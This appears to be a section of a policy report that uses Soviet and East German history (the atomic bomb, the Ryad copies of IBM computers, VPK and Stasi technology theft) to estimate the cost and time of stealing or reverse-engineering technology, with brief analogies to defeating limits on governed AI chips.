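The project had no spending limit. A government decree that Artemov quotes gave its orders precedence "regardless" of what the rest of the economy needed. Builders could start work without approved designs or cost estimates. The finance ministry did not review the budget and was only told how much to set aside. Artemov's figures, compiled from archives and earlier histories, give an idea of the scale.

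| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the state's capital investment | 1946–1950 | 3% |
| Share of the state's capital investment | Early 1950s | Up to 4% |
| Capital plan for the atomic industry | 1950–1954 | 20 billion roubles, raised to 27 billion, then exceeded |
| Staff of the atomic organisations | Early 1950s | 145,000 |
| Uranium miners and mill workers in Eastern Europe | Early 1950s | 190,000 |
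| Prisoners, military builders and hired workers in construction | Early 1950s | 260,000 |

The three groups of workers add up to 595,000 people, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. This total leaves out the staff of the many factories that supplied the Soviet project. Artemov says the available data are not sufficient to count them.

These numbers describe building an arsenal more than making a first bomb. The capital plan dates from October 1949, after the first test, and its target was 153 bombs. Only scattered counts exist for the earlier period. Medvedev counts 45,000 builders at Mayak in 1948, including prisoners and soldiers. Reed and Kramish also give 45,000 workers, but add "uncounted thousands" of prisoners.

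"No limit" was also not quite true in practice, because the members of Beria's committee were responsible for the rest of the economy too and sometimes refused requests. At a party meeting in July 1953, one of Beria's deputies in the project complained that Beria had told them they were spending too much and should keep within the five-year plan. Beria had just been arrested, and his colleagues had every reason to accuse him of something, but the complaint fits the way the capital plan worked, since the committee set a figure and then raised it.

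### Why there is no reliable total

Artemov gives no total in roubles or dollars for 1945 to 1949 and writes that only "the most general data" exist on the project's cost. He cites estimates that creating and testing the first bombs cost the Soviet Union and the United States about the same, and that the Soviet programme of 1945–1953 cost roughly as much as the American one of 1941–1950. He calls these estimates very approximate, and they are too imprecise to use as a programme cost.

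Soviet planners set prices, so spending in roubles did not measure what something would have cost on a market. The capital plan of 27 billion roubles would come to $6.75 billion at the official rate of four roubles to the dollar, which Moscow fixed in 1950, but that rate did not reflect what roubles could buy. A realistic figure would require working out what the same concrete, machines and labour would have cost in the United States.

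Much of what the project used never appeared in its accounts. In 1948 Beria's committee took the site of a new car factory in Novosibirsk for a uranium plant, without warning the automobile ministry, which had already spent 60 million roubles on the factory. Supplier ministries paid for their own new workshops, and the German uranium was war booty. Prisoners received extra food and shorter sentences for meeting their targets, so the wage bill is a poor measure of what their labour was worth, let alone of what they suffered. According to Medvedev, the authorities sent some prisoners who had finished their sentences into permanent exile in the Far East to protect the project's secrets.

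The share of investment avoids some of these problems because both figures are in roubles. If investment was about a fifth of Soviet output, which is an assumption, 4 percent of investment would be about 0.8 percent of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. The Soviet figure covers construction and equipment but not running costs. Planned prices could also distort the share, for instance if machinery was priced too low.

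### How much time the theft saved

A common estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The people closest to the evidence are more cautious, and neither Barkovsky nor Zhang says how much time it saved. Barkovsky said that it saved time but rejected the idea that it had played the most important part. Zhang gives it more weight, but concludes that the Soviet Union could have done all the research alone with considerably more time and resources.

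As a rough check, the test dates seem to support a saving of about two years. The Soviet Union tested what Reed and Kramish describe as its first "native" design on 24 September 1951, 25 months after it tested the copy. But the designers had put the copy first, so they might have finished their own design sooner if they had worked on nothing else. They had also learned from building and testing the copy, which would have sped up work on the second bomb.

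A bigger problem is that the supply of plutonium, rather than the design, set the date of the test. Sokhina's plant had not produced enough plutonium for one bomb until the end of June 1949, and the test followed two months later. The stolen blueprint therefore saved time only if Soviet designers would have needed longer without it than the plant needed to produce the plutonium. Information about reactors and plutonium could have brought the test forward more directly.

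Comparing the two countries' timelines does not establish how much time theft saved. The Soviet Union took 32 months from its first chain reaction to its first test, and the United States took 31. Theft may have saved very little time once the industrial work began, or it may have offset the delays caused by a ruined economy and a lack of uranium. The diffusion plant gives some support to the second explanation. Soviet engineers had to develop its machinery largely by themselves, and the plant reached capacity 16 months after the plutonium bomb. But Beria's project gave plutonium the highest priority, which may explain part of that gap.

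Espionage probably also helped at the start. Zhang argues that the project would have begun much later without it. But the project had few people and little money until August 1945, and Hiroshima would have convinced Stalin to fund it in any case. The early reports may have mattered mainly because they helped Kurchatov have a sound plan ready when the money came. Espionage therefore plausibly saved one to two years in total, though the evidence would also fit less than one year or more than two.

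### What the theft cost

The acquisition cost does not appear in any of these accounts, but it must have been small. Fuchs took no money, and Barkovsky said the services recruited agents through ideology. The state still had to pay intelligence officers abroad and an office in Moscow that translated and analysed what they sent.

Kozlov found that in October 1949 the government set aside about 16.5 million roubles for prizes for the project's scientists, including a million each for Kurchatov and Khariton. The diffusion plant alone had cost billions. Even if the spying had cost ten times as much as the prizes, it would have come to about 0.6 percent of the 1950–1954 capital plan, so nearly all the spending was replication cost.

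Design was the cheap part of the Soviet project, as it had been in the American one, and Soviet spies were most successful at stealing design information. A leaked design for a governed chip would likewise save an attacker little money if the attack needed a new industry, but it could remove most of the cost if the attack needed only a laboratory that the state already had.

### A test that came too early

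American officials had expected their monopoly to last much longer. Reed and Kramish say that the lack of uranium led these officials to believe a Soviet bomb was decades away. In a foreword to Shamberg's study, the US Air Force colonel Raymond Franck says early Cold War policy was based on the assumption that the monopoly would last about a decade, and calls the 1949 test "at least five years too early for Western comfort". Both accounts were written later and differ by at least ten years, so they do not establish exactly how wrong the forecasts were.

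Forecasts of the Soviet bomb may have gone wrong by underestimating how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. In 1945 it had about five tonnes and few known deposits, and an analyst projecting from that would have expected a long wait. Such a projection would have left out the German stocks, the mines of Saxony and Czechoslovakia, and the number of people Stalin was willing to put to work. Some early American intelligence reports pointed to Soviet progress, but they were controversial. The United States was certain only after it had collected radioactive debris from the test. The chemist Albert Ghiorso worked out from traces of plutonium in rainwater that the Soviet reactor had already been running for about a year.

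## The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM mainframes

The atomic bomb that the Soviet Union copied from the United States stayed useful for years, but computers went out of date much faster. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to copy the System/360, IBM's best-selling line of large computers. They called their version the Unified System (ES in its Russian initials) or Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". By the time it was in regular production, IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

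### Why the System/360 was worth copying

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of more than a dozen computer models that differed greatly in speed and price but could run the same programs, provided they had enough memory. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, gives the example of a railway that tracks its wagons with a small computer at a small yard and runs the same programs on a larger computer at a larger yard. A customer who outgrew one machine could buy a bigger one without rewriting all its programs. IBM had built more than 35,000 of these computers by 1970.

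Different models of Soviet computer could not share programs, and users modified their machines so much that two computers of the same model often could not either. The factories supplied little software, so each computer centre wrote its own. In September 1969 the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the main government commission on computing, told officials that the country's software was roughly at the American level of 1960. His remark appears in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, a first-hand account by V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who designed one of the first Ryad machines and later ran the programme.

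The Soviet Union had tried to build its own family of computers, the Ural series, but the three models were only partly compatible, and Goodman doubts that the factory made more than 1,000 of them. By copying the 360, the Soviet Union could use IBM's large library of programs, much of it in the public domain. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), Soviet planners cared even more about avoiding risk, and the 360 was already known to work.

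### The decision and the objections to it

The Ministry of the Radio Industry first turned to Moscow's Institute of Precision Mechanics, which built the country's fastest computers. The ministry disliked the 1966 report it got back and complained that the institute's staff were not interested in a family of compatible computers. The institute and the Ural designers in Penza both wanted their own machines as the basis of any national series, so the ministry gave the project to another design bureau.

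In January 1967 Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended IBM's architecture, the instructions and data formats that programs rely on, as distinct from the circuits that carry out those instructions. Some specialists doubted that it made sense to follow a design when a Western embargo limited their access to its documentation. Others thought copying was degrading, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). The government approved the programme that December.

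The most serious challenge came in 1969 from Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural series and was now in charge of Ryad's software. He had earlier argued for a Soviet design, but now wanted to copy computers that the British company ICL and the German company Siemens made under an American licence, because the technology was easier to get and the companies were willing to help. His opponents answered that IBM's software was better and that a great deal of work was already done. The minister sided with them in December 1969, and Rameev left the project. Przhijalkovskiy was one of those opponents, so his account may not present Rameev's case fairly. Rameev's proposal was close to an open purchase, and finding the cost of denial would require comparing Ryad with such a purchase.

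By then Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined Ryad, most of them reluctantly, since several already held licences to build Western-style computers. Hungary and Czechoslovakia insisted on using their own designs, which were not fully compatible with the rest. The table shows how the countries divided the work and how the machines performed, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977).

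| Model | Developed mainly by | Rough IBM equivalent | Speed in thousand operations a second (planned / actual) | Memory in thousand characters (planned / typical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | Hungary | None (French design) | 10 / 5–7 | 64 / 16 |
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union, Bulgaria | 360/30 | 20 / 15–17 | 256 / 64 |
| ES-1030 | Soviet Union, Poland | 360/40 | 100 / 60–70 | 512 / 128 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 360/50 | 380 / 250–300 | 1,024 / 256 |
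| ES-1050 | Soviet Union | 360/65 | Still in development in 1975 | – |
| ES-1060 | Soviet Union | Largest 360s | Still in development in 1975 | – |

The partners also gave Soviet military inspectors control over the final designs. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this did more harm than good. It made the equipment heavier, slower to develop and more expensive, although the Defence Ministry bought no more than a fifth of the machines.

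### What CoCom blocked

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal body based in Paris. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. CoCom could also allow exceptions, so Eastern European countries bought some IBM 360s legally while the Soviet Union acquired others in secret.

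The controls had more effect on factories than on finished computers. By 1973, according to the CIA, the Soviet Union had bought several dozen machines for etching circuit boards, mostly from the United States, for about $2 million. It had reportedly also bought two complete circuit-board factories from France. It had failed to buy a complete factory for integrated circuits, the chips that the new computers needed, though individual American, British, Japanese and French machines were reaching Soviet chip plants. The US government also refused to let an American company sell the Soviet Union two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disk packs.

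### From manuals to working machines

The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical information, both published and confidential, had helped the Ryad developers more than the machines they took apart. This is plausible, because a compatible computer has to do what the manual describes, whatever its internal design. Soviet owners of legally exported IBM computers could also take part in SHARE, a users' group that exchanged programs.

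The CIA reported in 1977 that the Soviet Union had also secretly acquired an unknown number of 360s in the mid-to-late 1960s. Przhijalkovskiy, however, recalls that the designers lacked both proper documentation and working IBM machines. Both accounts could be true if the material reached some institutes and not others, which would fit the secrecy within Soviet industry. A sample was of limited use in any case because, as the CIA had pointed out in 1973, having a computer to inspect does not reduce the work of getting from a laboratory model to mass production.

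Soviet engineers then redesigned the machine around Soviet parts. IBM had built the 360 from hybrid circuits, which combine separate components in one package. The Soviet engineers instead used integrated circuits modelled on a series from Texas Instruments. They could not reproduce the American circuits exactly and had to add a transistor to reach a similar speed.

The change of parts also made IBM's microcode practically useless. Microcode was the stored sequence of smaller steps that each instruction triggered in most 360 models. IBM had timed it for its own circuits, and Soviet circuits ran at different speeds. The developers of the ES-1020 may have tried to use IBM's microcode anyway, which could explain why the first machines failed. Soviet programmers eventually wrote new microcode for each model.

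The Soviet bloc could use more of IBM's operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's resources, but Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to adapt this software as IBM had taken to write it. The work was tedious, and young programmers disliked it. The Soviet versions kept IBM's English commands, so some computer operators had to work with a dictionary.

East Germany followed IBM's design more closely. Its engineers dismantled an IBM computer, measured the parts and analysed the circuits. The CIA estimated in 1977 that reaching production prototypes of the ES-1040 took at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work. The ES-1040 was the most reliable machine in the series and could run an unmodified IBM operating system. In 1977 the CIA described it as an attempt at complete duplication, but by 1980 its analysts had examined a circuit board that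 did not seem to come from any Western design. Skilled engineering and close contacts with West German companies probably contributed as much to East Germany's success as exact copying did.

A team of 1,000 people, the size RAND assumes for its most capable attacker, would have needed seven years to do East Germany's 7,000 person-years of work. But East Germany was building a whole computer, which is a much larger task than disabling one function of a working chip.

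### Disks, memory and chips

Production was harder than design. The Minsk factory shipped its first batch of ES-1020s in early 1972 but, according to Goodman, took them back for redesign within two months. Regular production began late that year, about three years behind schedule.

Chips were the first shortage. The CIA calculated that building 3,000 small Ryads a year would take 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, but the Soviet Union made perhaps 30 to 40 million in 1972 for all purposes. Military customers had first choice of the good ones. The ES-1050 needed a faster type of circuit, which ran so hot that, for long periods after installation, some of the computers barely worked.

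Its designers also mounted these circuits on boards with 12 layers, when American engineers typically used no more than four for the same job. The CIA suspected that they had relied on Western articles praising multilayer boards and had not noticed that American companies, having tried to manufacture them, were losing enthusiasm because so many came out faulty.

Memory was the next problem. Computers of this period stored working data in magnetic rings called cores. Soviet factories had trouble making the 0.6-millimetre cores in the original plans and used 0.8-millimetre ones, which needed more power and gave off more heat. This is probably partly why typical machines had only a quarter of the planned memory.

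Disk drives were the Ryads' most persistent weakness. They held the programs and data that did not fit in memory. Most Ryads of the early 1970s used Bulgarian drives that stored 7.25 megabytes or imported drives that stored 30. Bulgaria had to buy many of its recording heads, the parts that read and write the data, from the West. Dust and temperature changes caused frequent breakdowns. Many IBM programs would not run on a Ryad without changes, partly because they needed more disk space than it had.

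### Money, people and output

Nobody has published accounts for Ryad that would give a reliable programme cost. The figures that exist are of very different quality.

| Measure | Figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 10 billion roubles ($13.8 billion at the official rate) | Dorodnitsyn's forecast in 1967 |
| IBM's cost for the 360 | $5 billion | Estimate that the CIA cites |
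| Scientists and engineers | 20,000 | Soviet official's statement |
| Technicians and workers | 300,000 at 70 plants | Soviet official's statement |
| Ryads built in 1971–75 | About 1,700, some 80% of them Soviet | CIA estimate |
| Value of Soviet Ryad output in 1971–75 | 937 million roubles | CIA estimate from list prices |

Dorodnitsyn gave the figure of 10 billion roubles before the work had properly started, so it should not be read as money spent. The project was later so short of staff and funds that it postponed the ES-1060. The figure also exceeds the value of all the computers the Soviet Union produced between 1971 and 1975, which official statistics put at just under 9 billion roubles. It might be right if it included new factories and years of programming, but the CIA repeats it without a breakdown.

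The figure of 300,000 workers is also doubtful. The whole American computer industry employed about 172,000 people in 1972, and the CIA called the Ryad figure "astonishingly high". It comes to more than 4,000 people per plant, so it probably includes everyone on the payroll, even those who made other products. The figure of 20,000 scientists and engineers is more plausible. If they had all worked full-time from 1969 to 1973, the total would be 80,000 person-years, and four machines as demanding as East Germany's would account for 28,000 of those.

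The bloc appears to have paid heavily for each computer. At the official exchange rate, an ES-1030 cost about five times as much as the similar IBM model and an ES-1050 nearly three times as much, though these prices were for early, small-scale production.

The programme took five years from the government's approval in December 1967 to regular production. It may have taken longer, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior Soviet official leaked a decision to copy the 360 about ten years before the article.

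### How far behind the copies were

In August 1973 the CIA reported that Ryad was at least three years late. Soviet planners seemed to have hoped for 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. That forecast was a little too pessimistic. The CIA later estimated 1975 production at 886 machines, and by then the Minsk factory had stopped making the older Minsk-32, whose production the CIA had expected it to keep expanding. But the five-year total was only 10 to 15 percent of what the planners had wanted.

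IBM had meanwhile brought out the System/370. One of its main advances was virtual memory, which lets a program treat disk space as extra working memory. The bloc announced a second Ryad series modelled on the 370 in October 1974, when the first was only just reaching large-scale production. In *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, a survey of the programme, Davis and Goodman (1978) judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance.

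In 1980 the CIA expected the Soviet bloc to fall further behind. It estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, and predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. IBM was also moving parts of its operating system into confidential microcode, which was harder to copy than published software.

By 1985 the prediction looked too pessimistic for large computers, at least by date of first delivery. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that both Ryad series had appeared seven to eight years after the IBM originals. The American lead was at least three years in memory devices, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in high-performance disks. The agency added about four years to the lead in large computers when it also considered quantity, quality and value for money. Even with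 a constant delay, the performance gap widened, because each new IBM generation was so much better than the last.

### Whether copying was a mistake

Copying may have kept the bloc behind. A country that waits for a rival's product to succeed before it starts work will always be late, and compatibility with IBM made future Ryads depend on IBM's choices. The timing gives this some support, because earlier Soviet machines had shorter delays than Ryad's seven to eight years. The transistorised M-220 appeared in 1964, six years after the first large American commercial computer with transistors, and the Ural series came four or five years after the IBM machines that Goodman considers its real counterparts.

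But Soviet designers who didn't copy IBM had the same problem. The Elbrus, a very fast computer from the institute that had lost the Ryad contract, was supposed to combine up to ten processors. In the early 1980s, nearly all the Elbrus machines that the CIA knew about had only one processor, and the institute was probably producing only five to ten machines a year. Slow disks also limited the computer's performance.

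A comparison within the Ryad series also points to components as the main cause. The Polish ES-1032 and the Soviet ES-1033 had the same architecture and nearly the same speed. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the Polish machine used Texas Instruments-type circuits, while the Soviet one used the Soviet version. The Polish machine came out two years earlier, took up a third less space and used little more than half the power. An original Soviet design of the same period would have needed the same Soviet chips.

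On the other reading, Ryad gave the bloc thousands of usable computers. About 1,700 existed by the end of 1975, and the CIA expected 5,000 to be in use in the Soviet Union by 1980. Goodman stresses how much they improved daily work. Soviet users had been entering data on paper tape, or with card readers that jammed and crushed the cards. Ryad gave them card readers that worked, disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters.

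Not all of these computers were a net gain. To make room for Ryads, the Minsk factory stopped making the Minsk-32, which it could have kept producing. The main benefit was that the new machines were better and could share programs, but users did not take full advantage of them. Soviet computers ran for 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western companies considered at least 16 necessary to justify the expense.

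The second reading fits the evidence better. The bloc started with little software and poor components, and copying gave it some of the software it lacked without making the component problem much worse. Copying did not let the bloc catch up, but its industry probably could not have done so by any other route.

It is less clear how much of the delay CoCom caused. Washington refused to license the plants for magnetic tapes and disks, and the Soviet Union later lagged furthest in that kind of storage, so the refusal may have mattered. Yet in 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory for another type of computer memory, able to make 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the factory produced fewer than eight million, about 4 percent of its capacity, because the Soviet metal was poor. The CIA's 1985 list of reasons for the Soviet lag included central planning, secrecy, production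 quotas and weak incentives, but not export controls. Export controls therefore caused at most the full delay of seven to eight years, and possibly much less.

The CIA also estimated that a team of engineers and technicians would need one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor. An AI chip now remains useful for frontier development for about that long after its successor appears. Today's chips are vastly more complex than those of 1985, so the work would take longer, but an attacker would not have to reproduce the whole chip to remove a limit.

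## Organised theft of Western technology by the Soviet Union and East Germany

Soviet spies had stolen the design of an atomic bomb, and Soviet engineers had copied a family of computers to make the Ryad series. By the 1970s the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology routinely, with lists of items to obtain, price limits and an annual report on the results. These records make it possible to estimate what the technology cost to acquire, which nobody has established for the bomb or the Ryad computers.

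### How ministries ordered Western technology

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) was a small group of ministers who oversaw Soviet weapons production. The CIA described the VPK's collection system in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which the US defence secretary released in September 1985. The paper named no author, but Robert Gates (1985), the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in letters accompanying copies that the style might look familiar.

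Design bureaus in 12 industries started the process by asking for a Western document, a sample or both. The VPK turned their requests into a list, with priority codes and price limits, and divided it among the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence) and civilian bodies such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade. Eastern European intelligence services took on part of the work. One entry required the KGB to get IBM's documentation, dated 1974 or later, for three models of the System/370. Another set a limit of 170,000 roubles for memory components that three ministries wanted for a cruise missile's computer. The ministries evaluated what they received, and the VPK combined their evaluations into a yearly report for the Communist Party's Central Committee.

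The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases. The CIA put that at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power, which is more than RAND allows its most capable attacker for one operation. But the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year by the early 1980s, so the average was about $400,000 per request. The spending limit was $140,000 for documents on the space shuttle's control system and more than $3.5 million for an American torpedo.

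The fund was for purchases, so it probably did not cover the collectors' wages. The CIA estimated that the KGB's technology directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had another 1,500 officers abroad, who collected technology as part of their job.

A separate programme, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, bought production equipment in bulk, partly through smugglers. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. This programme supplied machines that factories could use directly, whereas the VPK wanted single items to copy.

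### The Farewell dossier

Western governments learned the scale of the system in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated stolen technology. He photographed 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which called him Farewell. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. The documents listed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted, and named more than 200 officers of Line X, the branch that collected technology abroad.

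Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed giving Line X faulty versions of the items on its list. By his account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. He thought the plan would work even if the Soviet Union discovered it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had collected. A state that stole the design of a governed chip would also have to worry that the design was doctored, though it could test the design against real chips.

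Weiss helped to devise the operation and claims that nobody detected it, so his account of the damage needs independent support. The expulsions that followed are better documented. The CIA counted 141 Soviet citizens expelled from 25 countries in 1983 alone. Weiss says that about 200 intelligence officers and sources were expelled or compromised, and that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1983.

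### What the Soviet Union obtained

The CIA's paper gives these figures for the VPK's programme.

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for purchases | Each year | About 500 million roubles ($1.4 billion) |
| Equipment obtained | 1976–80 | More than 30,000 pieces, of which about half helped to improve weapons or military equipment |
| Documents obtained | 1976–80 | More than 400,000, of which about a fifth helped |
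| Requests fully met | 1976–80 | More than 3,500 |
| Share of requests met | Early 1980s | About one-third a year |
| Claimed savings in research costs | 1976–80 | 1.4 billion roubles |
| Claimed savings in 1980 alone | 1980 | About 400 million roubles ($640 million) |

The CIA estimated that about 90 percent of the documents Soviet collectors obtained were unclassified. Many came from public databases and conferences, so much of the collection was not theft in the usual sense. But of the items that Soviet officials valued most, about 70 percent were probably classified or under some kind of export control, and intelligence services helped obtain about 90 percent.

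Weiss says Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, a much higher success rate than the CIA gives. The two figures may be compatible, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the remaining requests each year, they would have met about 70 percent after three years. Weiss was also counting only the KGB's share of the work.

### Why the savings are doubtful

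The ministry that requested an item also estimated how much the item had saved. If it reported large savings, it could expect support for its next request, and the KGB and GRU could use the same figures to show their own worth. Nobody could check the figures, because they were estimates of what research would have cost if it had been done.

The CIA acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but thought these figures were conservative. The figures probably left out capital costs, and they included each saving only in the year of the acquisition. But American officials also had a reason to prefer high figures, because they were circulating thousands of copies of the paper to persuade companies and allied governments to tighten security. The New York Times (1985) reported that the paper relied largely on internal Soviet documents, so any exaggeration in them probably carried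 over into the paper.

Even if the figures are accurate, the claimed savings of 1.4 billion roubles look small next to the fund, which at half a billion roubles a year comes to 2.5 billion over the five years. One explanation is that the VPK spent much less than it set aside, since it met only a third of requests a year. The CIA also judged that bulk smuggling was worth far more than the VPK's purchases, yet put the smuggling total at "perhaps billions of dollars" over two decades, which is hard to reconcile with the VPK actually spending $1.4 billion a year. The fund is therefore better evidence of what Soviet leaders were willing to pay than of what the technology cost to acquire.

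Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* repeats far larger estimates, given to Congress, that technology transfer had saved the Soviet Union well over $100 billion in military research. At the 1980 rate in the CIA's paper, saving that much would have taken more than 150 years.

The Soviet Union mostly used stolen technology to make its weapons more sophisticated, which may have mattered more than the money it saved. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved 35 million roubles and five years of development. But the CIA found that the basic time the Soviet Union needed to field an advanced weapon stayed about the same.

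### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany tried to use stolen technology to build a whole industry. According to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, the country's leaders learned in 1977 that it was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. That June they declared microelectronics a key technology. Marotz and Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the secret police's records, both put the spending in the billions, which is too vague to use as a programme cost but shows the order of magnitude.

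The programme's best-known product was a memory chip that could store a million bits, or about 35 typed pages. The Politburo approved it on 11 February 1986, according to Jungle World, a German weekly. East German companies, including the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, had to develop much of the production equipment themselves, such as machines that draw circuit patterns with a beam of electrons.

Zeiss also placed orders with the Stasi, the secret police, much as Soviet ministries did with the VPK. That November Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Zeiss, requested documents and samples of a Western one-megabit chip. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) quotes records of three deliveries, dated between May and September 1988, that included chip samples and manufacturing information. If the dates are right, the last one arrived nine days before Zeiss presented its own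 chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader, on 12 September. These deliveries probably came too late to shape the design, though they could have helped with production.

Shortly before the ceremony, some employees swapped the original chip for a similar one, and Honecker received the substitute, according to Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*.

By then Toshiba's equivalent had been in mass production for two years. Marotz puts the East German chip's unit cost at about 100 times that of its Western counterpart, partly because a research centre in Dresden made the chips in small numbers, so each one carried a large share of the fixed costs. Pilot production began only in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell, so nobody knows how far the cost would have dropped in a full-scale factory. But East Germany needed affordable chips for the machine tools it exported, and a few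 working samples did not meet that need.

### What smugglers charged

East Germany also bought Western parts on the black market. *Out of Sight*, a study of East German industrial espionage, reports that in March 1985 a West German businessman received 60,000 West German marks for 3,000 semiconductors and a computer monitor that he had brought in. That is at most 20 marks per semiconductor. The mark-up can't be calculated without knowing which semiconductors they were and what a legal buyer paid for them.

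The CIA gave only a general description of how the smugglers were paid. Some charged a fixed fee and others a percentage of the purchase price, and they could charge more if a delivery became riskier. The CIA judged that Soviet buyers paid "lucrative, but not outrageous prices". The smugglers took on most of the legal risk. Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler, at one point ran more than 75 firms. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. Late in 1983 he tried to send seven large American computers to the Soviet Union, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment.

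The embargo could still have harmed the buyer considerably when the mark-up was small, because the mark-up leaves out seized goods, delays and machines that arrived without anyone to service them. Evading the embargo also burdened the factories. At Zeiss, the Stasi imposed strict security, partly to hide the purchase of embargoed goods, and the historian Reinhard Buthmann finds that these excessive rules spread beyond the company's military work.

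### Measuring the effect on productivity

The best evidence on what espionage achieved comes from the Stasi's own database, which survived the fall of the regime largely by luck. It records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied, mostly between 1970 and 1989. Evaluators tagged each piece with keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson assigned the most common keywords to 16 industries to count how many reports each industry received each year. Computers and electronics received by far the most, about 100,000.

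They then compared the reports with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity in the same industry. In simplified form, their main equation is:

change in gap = ρ × (reports ÷ output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × (initial gap) + industry and year effects

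The change covers three years, and the reports and patents come from the three years before. The industry effects remove steady differences between industries, and the year effects remove shocks that hit all industries at once. In the 2017 working paper, ρ is −0.049, with output in millions of euros. An increase of 1.4 reports per million euros, which is one standard deviation, therefore narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points.

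This does not by itself show that espionage caused the improvement. The Stasi might have spied hardest in industries it expected to fall behind, which would make espionage look less useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore predicted the flow of reports from where informants already worked in 1970, and in a separate test used the loss of reports when productive informants dropped out. Both methods gave larger effects. Overall, the reports did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries that did not receive them.

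In the final version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the working paper's data, East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989, so it would otherwise have been about 30 percent.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper's estimate is equivalent to a ratio about 6 percent lower, less than half the published figure. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, which summarises another draft, gives 9.5 percent.

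A few reports seem to have produced most of the benefit. Evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of graded reports "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect in the working paper. But reports rated low in value also seemed to help more than average ones, so the grades may be unreliable.

Espionage helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, probably because its engineers could make better use of what they received. The working paper found no clear effect in the quarter of cases with the widest gaps. In electronics, the gap was wide and grew despite the spying, with West German productivity rising from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage, but they apply the same average effect to every industry, so this may overstate how much spying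 helped the chip programme.

### Less research at home

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper, an extra 1.4 reports per million euros of output was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros, roughly half the East German average. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that espionage crowded out domestic research. Patents are an imperfect measure of that research, because engineers who adapt a foreign design may work just as hard and have less to patent. In the working paper's simulation, productivity without espionage is lower than it actually was, even when domestic patenting recovers, so the gain from espionage was larger than the loss.

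Copying may also have taught engineers too little about design. *LONGER LEADTIMES*, a CIA study of Soviet difficulties with Western technology, argued that people who study an imported machine can see what its designers did but are poorly prepared to develop it further, because they have not been through the design process themselves.

### Cheap documents and expensive factories

The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that its operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. At the unofficial exchange rate of 4.4 to one, that is about 17.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson's working paper puts the benefit of industrial espionage at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988, roughly 400 times the budget. The service's head of technical espionage claimed a benefit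 of more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year, which would be about 20 times the budget at the same exchange rate.

Neither ratio is a true rate of return. The 1988 benefit came from nearly two decades of spying, while the budget is for one year. The budget also covered political and military espionage, and it probably excluded many wages and the purchase of embargoed machines. Most importantly, it excluded the replication cost.

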